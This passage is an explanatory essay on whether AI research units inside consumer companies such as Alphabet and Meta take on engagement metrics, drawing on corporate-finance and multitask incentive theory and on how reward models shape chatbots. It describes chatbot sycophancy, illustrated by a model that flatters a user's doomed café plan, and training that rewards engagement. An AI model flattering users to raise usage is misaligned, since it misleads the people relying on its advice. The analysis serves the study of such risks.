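# Do AI research units inside consumer technology companies take on the companies' product metrics?

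## What would it mean for an AI lab to inherit a product metric?

Several of the most capable AI systems come from research units inside companies that sell advertising, run social networks or deliver parcels. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, belongs to Alphabet, the owner of Google Search and YouTube. Meta Superintelligence Labs belongs to Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A frontier unit is the part of a company that trains its most capable general AI models. A consumer parent is a company that owns a frontier unit and gets most of its revenue or users from consumer products. Consumer companies judge those products by product metrics, such as daily users, time spent, retention and revenue.

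A frontier unit with a new chatbot model almost ready for release has to decide which research projects get chips next quarter, what its training process should reward, and who may delay the launch if a safety test goes badly. Its parent company counts users and minutes of use every day. If the unit comes to base those decisions on the parent's numbers, it has inherited the parent's metrics. The worry is that it would then put those metrics ahead of making its models do what people actually want.

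### Users, minutes, money and alignment

Reach is the number of people who use a product, usually counted by day or by month. Engagement is how much and how often they use it, measured in minutes, sessions, messages or return visits. Revenue is the money the company takes in. Alphabet reported both reach and engagement for an AI product on its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, telling investors that the Gemini app had over 750 million monthly users and "significantly higher engagement per user" since the launch of Gemini 3.

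Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and also the research into how to do so. This definition is troublesome because developers and users may intend different things. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, separate three ideals that researchers call alignment. Task reliability means that a system does what its makers want. Social judiciousness means that a system, once in use, does not create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Takeover avoidance concerns powerful future systems that might optimise for outcomes harmful to humanity. These ideals can clash. For example, a recommender system, the software that picks the next video or post, may maximise clicks exactly as its designers wished, but critics may still call it misaligned with values such as truthfulness.

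A chatbot trained to maximise the minutes people spend on it would be in the same position. So the user's half of the definition has to matter. A model that pursues its owner's metric against what the user has asked for is not aligned, even if it faithfully carries out the owner's wishes.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to put her savings into a café, and the figures she pastes in show that the rent alone exceeds her projected sales. A blunt version of the chatbot points this out in its first reply, and she closes the app and doesn't open it again for a week. A flattering version calls the plan inspired, offers to design the menu and asks what she will name the place. She stays for forty minutes, comes back every evening and buys a subscription. The flattering version scores higher on the owner's dashboard for days of use, time spent and revenue, even though she still doesn't know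 that the café will lose money. Researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because of it in 2025.

The example is one-sided, since good advice also brings people back. PPC Land's *Meta reports 26 revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying, "We see usage increase as we improve our underlying models." He may well be right, but one would expect engagement to rise with either a better model or a more ingratiating one, and it is impossible to tell from the figure alone which caused the increase.

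Using the figure as a target makes it a worse measure. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this pattern in British monetary policy in the 1970s. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) quotes his observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) dates to 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

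A toy model shows why. Minutes of use are *m* = *u* + *f*, where *u* is time people spend because the answers are useful and *f* is time they spend because the chatbot flatters or nags them. Among chatbots that nobody has tuned for minutes, *f* varies little, so differences in *m* mostly reflect *u*, and the measure works. Training a chatbot to raise *m* rewards both kinds of minutes equally, so it will increase whichever is easier to produce. If flattery is easier, *m* rises while *u* stays the same or falls.

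AI developers know a version of this from benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare models. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three ways a score can stop reflecting the ability it is meant to measure: training on data that includes the test items, selective reporting, and tuning toward the tastes of the people who rate the answers. Organisations behave similarly without any algorithm. According to Wu (2025), cited in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, when regulators turn a broad policy aim into a specific test, such as one with a crash-test dummy, firms whose internal goals are not aligned overwhelmingly optimise for the test and neglect the aim.

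Harm to users can eventually cost a company money. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reported that Meta took a $9.89 billion charge in a single quarter for its settlement with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. A charge that large gives a parent company some reason to care about what its engagement figures leave out, though it comes long after the company has counted the minutes users spent on its products.

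### Agenda, training and authority

Inheritance can happen at three levels, and they call for different evidence.

The agenda is the choice of which projects get staff, compute (AI chips and computing time) and permission to publish. A team that studies how models deceive their overseers might lose its chips to a team that makes the app answer faster. Budgets, headcounts and publication rules would show these choices much better than public remarks do. For example, Meta (2025) opened an earnings call by reporting 3.5 billion daily users, and moments later Zuckerberg said he was "very focused on establishing Meta as the leading frontier AI lab". Both aims clearly matter to him, but the remarks don't show which he would put first if both needed the same chips.

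A lab inherits a metric in training when the metric, or a stand-in for it, shapes the model itself. This is most likely to happen in post-training, the stage after initial training when developers shape a model's behaviour with examples and rewards. A company could reward a model directly for longer conversations. It could also use a signal that correlates with engagement, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button or scores from a reward model, which rates another model's answers and is often trained on human ratings. With a stand-in, the company could end up training the model for engagement without anyone having decided to maximise time spent.

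Authority covers who decides on launches and who safety staff report to. A company's own announcements can be informative about this. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) describes the reporting lines after Google DeepMind's change of leadership in August 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the unit's new head, reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, and oversees Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app. One executive is therefore responsible for both the research and the consumer product. The memos don't describe what Gemini's training rewards.

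Evidence of a product metric at one level of a lab does not establish its presence at another. An executive with a user target may have the power to overrule a safety delay and never use it. A unit may spend most of its compute on a consumer app and still train the underlying model only on whether its answers are correct. A lab with no parent company may train on thumbs-up clicks because the data is plentiful and easy to collect, so finding such clicks in a training recipe does not show that anyone at headquarters asked for them. A person who controls budgets and launches can usually get a reward changed, so a shift in authority is a good reason to look for changes in training, but it does not show that they occurred.

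### Which units have consumer parents?

As of December 2026 the main candidates are these:

- Google DeepMind (Gemini). Owner: Alphabet. Google Search and related services brought in $63.35 billion of its $127.58 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).
- Meta Superintelligence Labs (Muse). Owner: Meta. Meta (2026) reported $59.36 billion from advertising out of $60.80 billion in second-quarter revenue.
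- xAI (Grok). Owner: SpaceX, which also owns the social network X. Its AI segment, including leased computing capacity, earned $7.56 billion of $14.6 billion in the third quarter, and connectivity, mostly Starlink satellite internet, $5.25 billion, as Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported.
- Microsoft AI (the MAI models). Owner: Microsoft. The main income is cloud computing and business software.
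- Amazon's Nova group. Owner: Amazon. Retail brings in the most sales, and cloud computing much of the profit.
- Alibaba's Qwen group. Owner: Alibaba. The main income is online shopping in China.
- ByteDance's Seed team. Owner: ByteDance. The main income is advertising and shopping on video apps such as Douyin and TikTok.

Meta is the clearest case of a consumer parent company, with nearly 98% of its revenue from advertising. Microsoft is a doubtful case. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Devices and Consumer segment brought in $15.48 billion of the company's $92.28 billion in quarterly revenue, about 17%, so Microsoft counts as a consumer parent only because many people use Windows and its other products personally.

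SpaceX is an even odder case because it rents chips to its own AI unit's rivals. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with xAI, had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute. At the full rate, that is $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of what the AI segment earned in the third quarter. Earning this much from rivals gives SpaceX reasons to ration compute that have little to do with how long people spend on X.

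### Rival explanations

Suppose one of these units moves researchers from safety work to its chatbot. If the parent company's metrics caused the move, the move should follow a change in what the parent measures. Managers should cite user numbers or time spent as the reason in internal documents, and similar labs without a consumer parent should make such moves less often.

If competition between labs, rather than an inherited product metric, led them to cut corners, every lab would cut the same ones whoever owned it, mostly around rivals' releases. A unit that shortens its safety tests a week after a competitor launches a stronger model appears to be responding more to competition than to its parent company's metric. The two causes can also work together, because a parent company may notice a rival only once its own user numbers start to fall.

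Business customers are a third possible cause, and a growing one. Alphabet's cloud revenue rose 103% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Search revenue rose 12%, according to Xinhua. In dollars, quarterly revenue grew by roughly $15.6 billion for Cloud and about $6.8 billion for Search. A company that wants more business revenue will have its researchers work on reliable agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, rather than on chatty companions. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, describing "spending tied directly to the value these agents deliver". That description is somewhat optimistic, because under usage-based billing the customer pays for what an agent consumes, and an agent that takes a roundabout path may consume more than one that finishes quickly. Business demand has its own product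 metrics, but they differ from minutes on a social feed, and evidence for one kind should not count as evidence for the other.

The remaining explanation is the preferences of the people in charge. Some leaders care about scientific discovery, some about beating a rival, and some about getting an assistant to as many people as possible. If preferences drive the agenda, it should shift when a leader leaves, even if the parent company keeps the same metrics. This explanation is the hardest to isolate because the same leaders often choose the metrics. When Google DeepMind changed leaders, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* described late models and stronger competitors. It also cited an outside executive's view that Demis Hassabis, the departing chief, cared more about other research directions. Google did not attribute the change to delays.

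### How far to trust the sources

Company statements are reliable about what a company counts and who reports to whom, since investors or employees would soon notice a mistake. A graphic in Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) put the Gemini app's 950 million monthly users alongside revenue growth in Search, Cloud and YouTube advertising, which is good evidence that Google presents reach as a measure of success. The same statements are much less reliable about motives, because executives speak to investors who want growth and to a public that wants safety, and they can usually find something true to tell each group.

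Financial filings carry legal penalties for false statements, so their figures are the most reliable available, but their emphasis is a weaker guide. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* counted words in the company's prospectus and found that AI terms made up 47% of the language specific to any one segment. Excluding X's older advertising business, the AI segment had produced 6.7% of revenue, compared with 61% for Starlink. Filings also contain almost nothing about how companies train models. Meta warns investors that its results depend on its ability to "retain or increase users and engagement levels", and that some of its user measurements have limits. These warnings show that engagement matters to Meta's income, but not whether it affects a reward model.

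Leaks are often the only evidence of what happens inside training teams and launch meetings. They come mostly from people who are unhappy enough to talk, who saw only one part of the company, and whom outsiders cannot question. When Axios reports one unnamed source's view that an executive handled Google's internal politics well, that is evidence only of what one person thinks. A leaked document deserves more weight than a recollection, and several independent accounts of the same meeting deserve more weight than one. The company's reply should appear with the claim, if only because a narrow denial can confirm what it leaves out.

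In controlled experiments, researchers can train two copies of a model that differ only in what the training rewards, then attribute any difference in flattery to the reward. This shows what a metric can do to a model, usually a small one, but not whether any company has done it. Companies also run their own experiments, called A/B tests, in which they give random groups of users different versions of a product and compare a metric. These tests involve real products and users, but the company decides which results to share. Showing that a particular company's metric made its model worse would require both an experiment in which the reward has that effect and a document or credible witness to establish that the company used that reward.

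## What does the economics of large firms predict?

Every company with more than one division must split its money, staff and chips among them, a process economists call an internal capital market. A start-up founder turned down by one investor can try another, but the head of a corporate research unit can ask only the executives at headquarters. Economists have argued since the late 1960s over whether those executives spend money better or worse than outside investors would. The question matters most for projects that take years to pay off, and an alignment research team is an extreme case because it may never have a customer.

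The budget mostly shapes a unit's agenda. A separate body of theory covers what people do once they have the budget, when their employer can measure only part of their work. People rewarded for a measured task tend to neglect an unmeasured one. Economists call this the multitask problem, and it bears more directly on training and launches. Economists developed these theories with conglomerates, schoolteachers and building contractors in mind, so applying them to AI labs takes some guesswork.

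### Why headquarters might protect research

Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, compared headquarters with a bank. Both provide funding, but headquarters also controls the divisions, so it can move funds from one project to another, which Stein called winner-picking.

Suppose an advertising business and a research lab could each borrow $1 billion against their own assets. The advertising business would turn its billion into $1.2 billion. The lab would turn its first billion into $1.6 billion and a second into $1.5 billion. As separate companies, they would borrow a billion each and end up with a total of $2.8 billion. A parent that owns both could borrow $2 billion against the combined assets, give it all to the lab and end up with $3.1 billion. The parent raises no more money than the two companies would separately, so the whole gain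 comes from moving money to the lab. A bank couldn't move the money this way, because an advertising company that it refused to lend to would go to another bank.

This can work even if the executives in charge are self-interested. Stein (1995), the working-paper version, allows for a headquarters whose dealings with investors are "fraught with agency problems", meaning that investors have good reason to doubt that managers will spend their money well. A chief executive who only wants a big, profitable empire will still tend to put the most profitable projects first.

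A research unit with no customers may be easier to fund inside a large company than on its own. Lenders want collateral or revenue, and the unit has neither, but its parent can borrow against the advertising business. Headquarters can also see unpublished results that the company would never show to an outsider, so it may fund a project that outside investors would turn down because they couldn't judge it.

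The same control lets headquarters stop funding the unit. Brusco and Panunzi (2005) quote Stein's remark that "headquarters' job is to pick winners and losers". Losing is worse for a corporate unit than for an independent lab, because the lab may find another investor, while the unit can't borrow against assets that belong to its parent. Brusco and Panunzi themselves worry about the division that provides the money. Its managers have less reason to earn profits if they expect headquarters to give those profits to somebody else. An advertising executive may well feel this way when the division's profits for the year buy chips for another team.

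Whether research gets funded also depends on how headquarters compares projects. Stein's model implies that internal capital markets may work better when headquarters oversees a small and focused set of projects, because a fixed budget requires ranking them and similar projects are easier to rank. A company can compare two versions of an advertising system with an A/B test in a week or two, but it has no such test for comparing an advertising system with a project on detecting deception in language models. Stein's model doesn't cover what executives do in that case, but it would be unsurprising if they fell back on the numbers they already had, such as users and revenue. The research unit could then inherit the company's product metrics even if everyone at headquarters acted in good faith.

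Even perfect winner-picking would not protect alignment research as such, because a winner in the model is a project that adds to the company's value. Research that stops a chatbot from embarrassing the company might qualify. Research on controlling much more capable future systems would mostly benefit people who never pay the company anything, including users of its competitors' products, so headquarters would still underfund it.

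Trouble elsewhere in a company can also reduce what it spends on research. Lamont (1997) found that when oil prices fell, oil companies cut investment in all their divisions, including Mobil's Montgomery Ward department stores. They even cut it in petrochemicals, which cheaper oil made more profitable. By analogy, a research unit could lose its chips after a bad year for advertising, even if its research was going well. Dai, Giroud and colleagues add in *A Q Theory of Internal Capital Markets* that headquarters should weigh a division's risk as well as its productivity, and that a company may spin off a productive division to raise cash. A research unit with uncertain prospects would therefore be safest with a parent that had plenty of money.

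### Why divisions might bargain for a share

In Stein's account headquarters decides and the divisions accept. Scharfstein and Stein (2000), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, let the division managers fight back. Each manager divides working time between running the division and becoming more employable elsewhere, for instance by going to industry conventions and giving talks. Scharfstein and Stein call the second activity résumé-polishing. Later the chief executive has to stop the manager from leaving, which requires

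*w* + *γθk*(*I*) ≥ *g*(*r*)

Here *w* is the manager's cash wage, *I* is the capital the division gets, and *θk*(*I*) is what the division produces with that capital, where *θ* is higher for more productive divisions. The manager enjoys a fraction *γ* of that output as prestige and perks. On the right, *g*(*r*) is the value of the outside offer the manager gets after spending *r* hours polishing a résumé.

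The chief executive can satisfy this condition with cash or with capital. She prefers to use capital, because she could spend the cash on things she likes or report it as profit, and she loses little by taking capital from a strong division whose manager is happy to stay anyway. The division that receives the capital therefore gets more than its prospects justify. Managers of weak divisions spend more time polishing their résumés, since they give up little by spending an hour away from an unproductive division. Strong divisions therefore subsidise weak ones, which Scharfstein and Stein call "socialism".

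The size of the distortion depends on how much the chief executive personally gains from the company's output, a fraction *φ*. At most, she will shift capital until an extra dollar in the strong division would produce 1 + *γ*/*φ* times as much as an extra dollar in the weak one. If *γ* and *φ* are equal, that is twice as much. If she cared about output exactly as investors do, *φ* would be 1, and with *γ* at 0.05 the gap could not exceed 5%. The distortion does not appear when both divisions are weak, because taking capital from one would mean paying its manager more to stay, so the chief executive might as well pay both managers in cash.

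A research unit with no revenue and a giant advertising business are very unequal divisions. If headquarters regards the research unit as weak, the model predicts that the unit will get more resources than its profits warrant. AI researchers can also improve their job prospects elsewhere unusually easily, by publishing good papers. Chips are a natural way to compensate them, because a researcher who wants to train large models may care more about compute than about another raise.

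The theory fits AI research units only loosely, though. Scharfstein and Stein accept that their result would reverse if managers in more productive industries got sufficiently better outside offers. A frontier unit may bring in little revenue now while its staff have very strong outside offers. The protection also goes to whoever can credibly threaten to leave. If the people who build the flagship model have better offers than the people who study its failures, the same bargaining that protects the unit from headquarters could leave its alignment team short of resources.

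Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000), in *The Cost of Diversity*, derive a similar pattern from a different model, in which headquarters has limited power over division managers. Each manager chooses between two investments. One pays off for the whole company if both divisions make it. The other pays less overall but suits the manager, perhaps by raising the manager's value on the job market. NBER's *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), a summary of the working paper, gives the example of Gucci handbags and Gucci perfume, which both rely on the brand's reputation for quality. Either line could raise its own profits by letting quality slip. When divisions have similar resources and opportunities, money goes to the better prospects, as Stein would expect. When they differ a lot, headquarters may have to send money to the weaker division to get it to cooperate.

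For an AI lab, the cooperative investment might be a model that search, advertising and the chatbot can all use, and the selfish one might be a series of papers that makes its authors famous. In this account, the research unit gets its chips in return for joint work, so its funding depends on its usefulness to the products even though it has no customers of its own. For years, DeepMind's revenue came from other Alphabet companies. Alignment research could be either kind of investment, depending on whether product teams find it useful.

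Rajan and colleagues used data on 108,050 firm-segment-years from 1979 to 1993, counting each line of business in a firm once per year. According to the NBER summary, diversified firms traded on average 9.6% below the value implied by single-business firms, although some traded at a premium. Firms with more varied opportunities across their divisions were worth less, and money also moved in the direction the model predicted.

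The average discount is weaker evidence than it looks, because struggling firms may be the ones that diversify. Chevalier (1999) found some of the supposed misallocation in pairs of firms that had not yet merged, so a shared headquarters could not have caused it. Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein (1999) compared divisions before and after their parents spun them off, and found that their investment responded less to opportunities before the spin-off. *Capturing Value From Investment Opportunities Under Product-Market Competition* (2025) notes that the favourable view of internal funding has become less common among strategy researchers despite conflicting evidence. It seems that some cross-subsidy is real and that its typical size is unknown.

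Scharfstein (1998) found that investment in conglomerates' divisions hardly responded to the divisions' opportunities, but responded more where top managers owned a larger stake in the company. Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, still owns a large stake. This suggests he would hand out fewer chips as favours, which would leave Meta's researchers more dependent on his own view of what the company needs.

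### What a bonus does to the work nobody measures

A research unit that has won its budget still has to decide how to spend it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the example of schoolteachers. If teachers are paid according to test scores, they may teach the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. They may also cheat, as a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, did in 1989 when she gave students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

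Consider a researcher who divides effort between raising a chatbot's daily users (*t*₁), which the company counts, and finding out how the chatbot misleads people (*t*₂), which it has no good way to count. The effort costs the researcher

½(*t*₁² + *t*₂²) + 0.5·*t*₁·*t*₂

The last part, the cross term, makes the tasks compete, since more work on one makes each further unit of work on the other more tiring. The researcher gets satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of either task, and the company adds a bonus *b* for each unit of *t*₁. The researcher will keep adding effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

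*t*₁ + 0.5·*t*₂ = 1 + *b*

*t*₂ + 0.5·*t*₁ = 1

Solving these gives *t*₁ = (2 + 4*b*)/3 and *t*₂ = (2 − 2*b*)/3. The table shows the results for three bonuses, and the results if the cross term is −0.5 and the tasks help each other.

| Bonus *b* | User growth, tasks compete | Safety work, tasks compete | User growth, tasks help | Safety work, tasks help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
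| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

When the tasks compete, a researcher offered a bonus of 1 stops doing safety work completely, even though nobody has ordered this and the researcher finds the work as worthwhile as before. Total effort rises by half, from 1.33 to 2, so a manager who judged by total effort would think the bonus a success.

When the tasks help each other, the same bonus raises effort on both. This could happen if studying how a chatbot misleads people also showed the team how to make its answers more accurate, and more accurate answers brought in users. Much of the disagreement about consumer AI companies is about the sign of this cross term, which is negative when the tasks help each other. Zuckerberg's remark that usage rises as the models improve is in effect a claim that it is negative. The sign may also change over time. A new chatbot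 that often misunderstands its users can gain users and become better aligned through the same fixes. Once those fixes have been made, the remaining ways to raise usage may include flattery. The tasks will also compete more in the weeks before a launch, when the same few engineers have to do both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom work out how large the bonus should be when nobody can measure the second task:

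*b* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂·*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the company gains from another unit of each task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the researcher does more of it, and *C*₁₂ is how much more tiring one task becomes as the researcher does more of the other. *r* is how much the researcher dislikes risk, and *σ*² is the noise in the measure.

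In the example with competing tasks, *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are 1 and *C*₁₂ is 0.5, so the best bonus with a perfect measure is *B*₁ − 0.5·*B*₂. If each task is worth 1 to the company, it should pay a bonus of 0.5. If the safety work is worth 2 instead, it should pay no bonus, and if the safety work is worth 3, the best bonus is −0.5, which means fining people for chasing users. Noise makes the best bonus smaller. With *rσ*² equal to 1 and both tasks worth 1, it falls from 0.5 to about 0.29. If the tasks help each other, the best bonus with a perfect measure rises to 1.5.

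These values measure what the work is worth to the company. If safety work is worth nothing to it, perhaps because all the benefit goes to outsiders, the best bonus is 1, the bonus at which safety work falls to zero. So neglecting the unmeasured task isn't necessarily a mistake in designing incentives. A company that understood the model perfectly would choose to neglect it if others bore the harm.

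The result also depends on how much the researcher cares about the unmeasured task. Someone who valued each unit of safety work at 1.5 instead of 1 would keep doing some of it until the bonus reached 2, while someone who valued it at 0.5 would do none even without a bonus. Weak incentives only let people act on motives they already have, so a lab's hiring matters as much as its pay.

Holmstrom and Milgrom go beyond weak incentives and argue that the best contract is sometimes a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. This holds when the job is worthless without the unmeasured task and the worker can shift effort freely between tasks. Their example is home remodelling. Delays are common and disruptive, yet owners seldom write a bonus for finishing on time into the contract. Such a bonus would give the builder a reason to rush, and the owner would lose the care and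 good advice that no contract can measure.

Employers can also split the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, if tasks are separable, an employer should give the hardest tasks to measure to one person and the easiest to another, even when the two people are identical. The employer can then pay the second person large bonuses without harming the first person's work. Google DeepMind has combined the jobs at the top since August 2026, with Koray Kavukcuoglu running both frontier research and the Gemini app. The model implies that a strong user target for the app would put pressure on the research, although Alphabet has not published his targets.

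Separating tasks into different jobs doesn't always solve the problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that a factory worker may always be able to trade quality for speed, in which case the two can't be split into separate jobs. Post-training looks similar, because the same rewards that make a chatbot pleasant also affect whether it is honest. Splitting jobs can also pass the problem up to the chief executive. If one executive runs the app and another runs alignment research, the chief executive still has to divide chips between them when the app's results are easier to measure.

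When an employer can't measure the work it wants done, it can ban activities that draw staff away from that work. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain much of bureaucracy this way. An office may forbid all personal telephone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours. For the same reason, a lab could forbid its staff to use session length as a training reward, even if using it a little would do no harm.

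### How research has fared inside large firms

Neither the theories nor comparisons between companies settle whether a corporate parent helps or harms research. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2014), the economist Amit Seru reports that conglomerates with more active internal capital markets did less novel research on average. He measured the amount of research by patents and its novelty by how often later patents cited them. He notes that the pattern could come from the kind of firm that conglomerates buy.

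To get around this, Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, compared firms acquired in diversifying mergers with firms whose planned mergers fell through. Both groups had attracted a buyer, so they should have been more alike than acquired firms and ordinary ones. He then used difference-in-differences, which compares how each group's patenting changed and so removes any fixed gap between them. The acquired firms then produced fewer and less novel innovations. The drop was larger when the buyer had a more active internal capital market.

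Seru also found that the drop came mostly from inventors becoming less productive after the merger, and much less from inventors leaving. An AI lab could likewise keep all of its famous researchers and still do less original work, a decline that the press, which follows departures closely, could miss. The acquirers also moved research outside the company through alliances and joint ventures, which suggests that they knew their own structure was poorly suited to it.

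Mergers do not fail at random, and a deal may collapse for reasons connected with the target's research. But Koh, Wang and You (2020), with a similar design, also found that acquired firms became less innovative than firms whose mergers were withdrawn. More broadly, though, they found that conglomerates produced more innovation than single-business firms while spending less on research. The advantage was greater where the businesses used related technology or where senior executives coordinated research. Google Search and Gemini use closely related technology, so this evidence suggests that an AI lab inside a search company could produce more innovation for the same spending than a lab inside a conglomerate of unrelated businesses. Its research could still shift towards the company's products.

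Argyres and Silverman (2004), in *R&D, Organization Structure, and the Development of Corporate Technological Knowledge*, expected research controlled by a central organisation to draw on a wider range of technologies and influence more later work than research controlled by divisions, because a central organisation can coordinate across units more easily and its staff can search further from current products. Patent data broadly supported these predictions. Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2019) warn that such studies only compare firms at one moment, so they can't show that centralising causes the differences. They then examined firms that changed their structure, and traced part of the effect to inventors who became better connected across the company.

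This seems to conflict with another of Seru's findings, that conglomerates with more novel research tend to have decentralised research budgets. Both could be true if research becomes less novel when researchers have to compete for headquarters' money every year. They avoid that competition in a division with its own budget or a central lab with a guaranteed one. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

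Pay matters as well as structure. From the late 1980s, American companies increasingly tied the pay of their research heads to company performance. *Innovation and Incentives* (Lerner and Wulf, 2007) found that greater long-term incentives for research heads, such as stock options, were associated with more heavily cited patents at firms with centralised research. It found no relation between short-term bonuses and innovation.

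Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory offers a possible explanation. They observe that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no performance pay. A franchisee who lets a restaurant decay loses its future value, so strongly rewarding current sales does less harm. Stock options similarly give a research head a small stake in the company's future value. However, the pay study found a correlation, and a company that wanted ambitious research might have chosen both the options and the projects. Share prices also leave out harms that the company never pays for.

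The best evidence on patient funding comes from biology. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation that funds people for five years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The US National Institutes of Health typically awarded shorter grants for projects that scientists had to define in advance. The economists compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mostly on government grants, adjusting for differences between the groups.

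Howard Hughes funding raised a scientist's output of papers by an estimated 39% and of papers in the top 1% by citations by 96%. The funded scientists also produced 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than any of their own earlier work. More hits and more flops would be expected if patient funding led people to take risks. However, the foundation picks its scientists carefully and may have spotted promise that publication records did not show. A company that wanted similar results would have to tolerate the flops, which look bad in a quarterly review.

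Large American firms moved away from in-house science between 1980 and 2006, according to *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018). Company scientists published less in a range of industries, and the stock market value associated with a firm's scientific research fell, while the value associated with patents held steady. Arora and colleagues concluded that changes in publication practice, such as greater secrecy, were unlikely to be the main cause. Science remained useful for invention, but the private benefit of doing it in-house seems to have shrunk. An earlier version of the paper linked the decline to globalisation and to firms narrowing their range of businesses.

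Bell Labs was the most famous exception, and its parent was a monopoly. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system until 1984 and paid for the laboratory largely through telephone charges. Bell Labs researchers invented the transistor in 1947, and the mathematician Claude Shannon published the founding paper of information theory there in 1948. The laboratory still served AT&T's business. The company wanted a better amplifier and switch than the vacuum tube, and the transistor was one. But because telephone networks last for decades and customers had no alternative provider, AT&T could plan for reliability twenty years ahead without tracking how many calls people made each week. After the 1984 breakup, AT&T faced stronger competition, and the laboratory gradually lost much of its freedom to do long-term research.

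### Conditions for shelter and for capture

Google's search business resembles AT&T's telephone business in some ways. It has been dominant and very profitable for two decades, so Alphabet could fund research with no obvious product. The bargaining models imply that DeepMind's researchers could also protect themselves from product metrics for as long as other employers were eager to hire them. A research unit is more likely to be protected when its parent is rich, the parent's main product faces little threat and the researchers can leave, especially if headquarters commits the budget for several years and gives the research head no user target.

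However, a parent company has to divide more than money among its units. Stein's winner-picking matters when resources are scarce, and a company with tens of billions of dollars in the bank can still be short of chips. Cloud computing makes this worse for research because it puts a rental price on every chip. Granting a research director's request for 10,000 chips means giving up income that the finance department can easily calculate, in exchange for results that nobody can value. An AI lab may therefore face tighter rationing than Bell Labs did, even inside a richer company.

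Capture, in which the research unit takes on its parent's metrics, is more likely when a rival threatens the parent's main product. AT&T's customers couldn't switch telephone companies, but someone who gets a better answer from another company's chatbot may not return to a search engine. Such a threat raises both the value of user growth to the parent, *B*₁ in the multitask model, and the bonus the parent should rationally pay for it. If the value of the unmeasured work stays the same, the company will want less of that work.

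The theories predict different timing. If the internal capital market is responsible, a unit should lose chips after its parent runs short of cash or computing capacity, however good its research is. If the multitask problem is responsible, the change should follow a new target or a merger of jobs, and it could happen while the unit's budget is growing. If a parent doubled its research unit's chips and, in the same month, made the head of research answerable for the chatbot's monthly users, the multitask problem would be a reason to worry despite the parent's apparent generosity.

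## How does an engagement metric get into a model?

After its initial training, a language model can continue a text plausibly, but it makes a poor assistant. Developers make it a better one through post-training. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes answers to many prompts, a reward signal scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. People can't score millions of answers by hand, so developers train a reward model to do it. They show raters two answers to the same prompt and record which one each rater prefers. If the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of *r*₁ and the other *r*₂, its training reduces −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ turns the gap between the scores into a probability that a rater would choose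 the preferred answer. The trained reward model reflects the raters' preferences, including any they might be embarrassed to admit.

Engagement can influence a model's behavior in four ways. A company can use its users' feedback as a reward. It can release the version of a model that brings more people back. It can fine-tune the model on answers that users liked. Or it can write a business goal into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before each conversation. Someone who inspected only the reward code could miss the last three.

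### User feedback as a reward

Take the woman who asked a chatbot whether to put her savings into a café. Suppose the developer scores each possible answer from 0 to 1 for quality and again for engagement, and combines the two:

reward = (1 − *w*)·quality + *w*·engagement

The corrective answer, which says that the rent exceeds her projected sales, scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for engagement. The flattering answer scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for engagement. If the developer ignores engagement, *w* is 0 and the corrective answer gets the higher reward, 0.8 compared with 0.5. For other values of *w*, the corrective answer's reward is 0.8 − 0.4*w* and the flattering answer's is 0.5 + 0.4*w*. The two rewards are equal at *w* = 0.375, and above that weight training favours the flattering answer.

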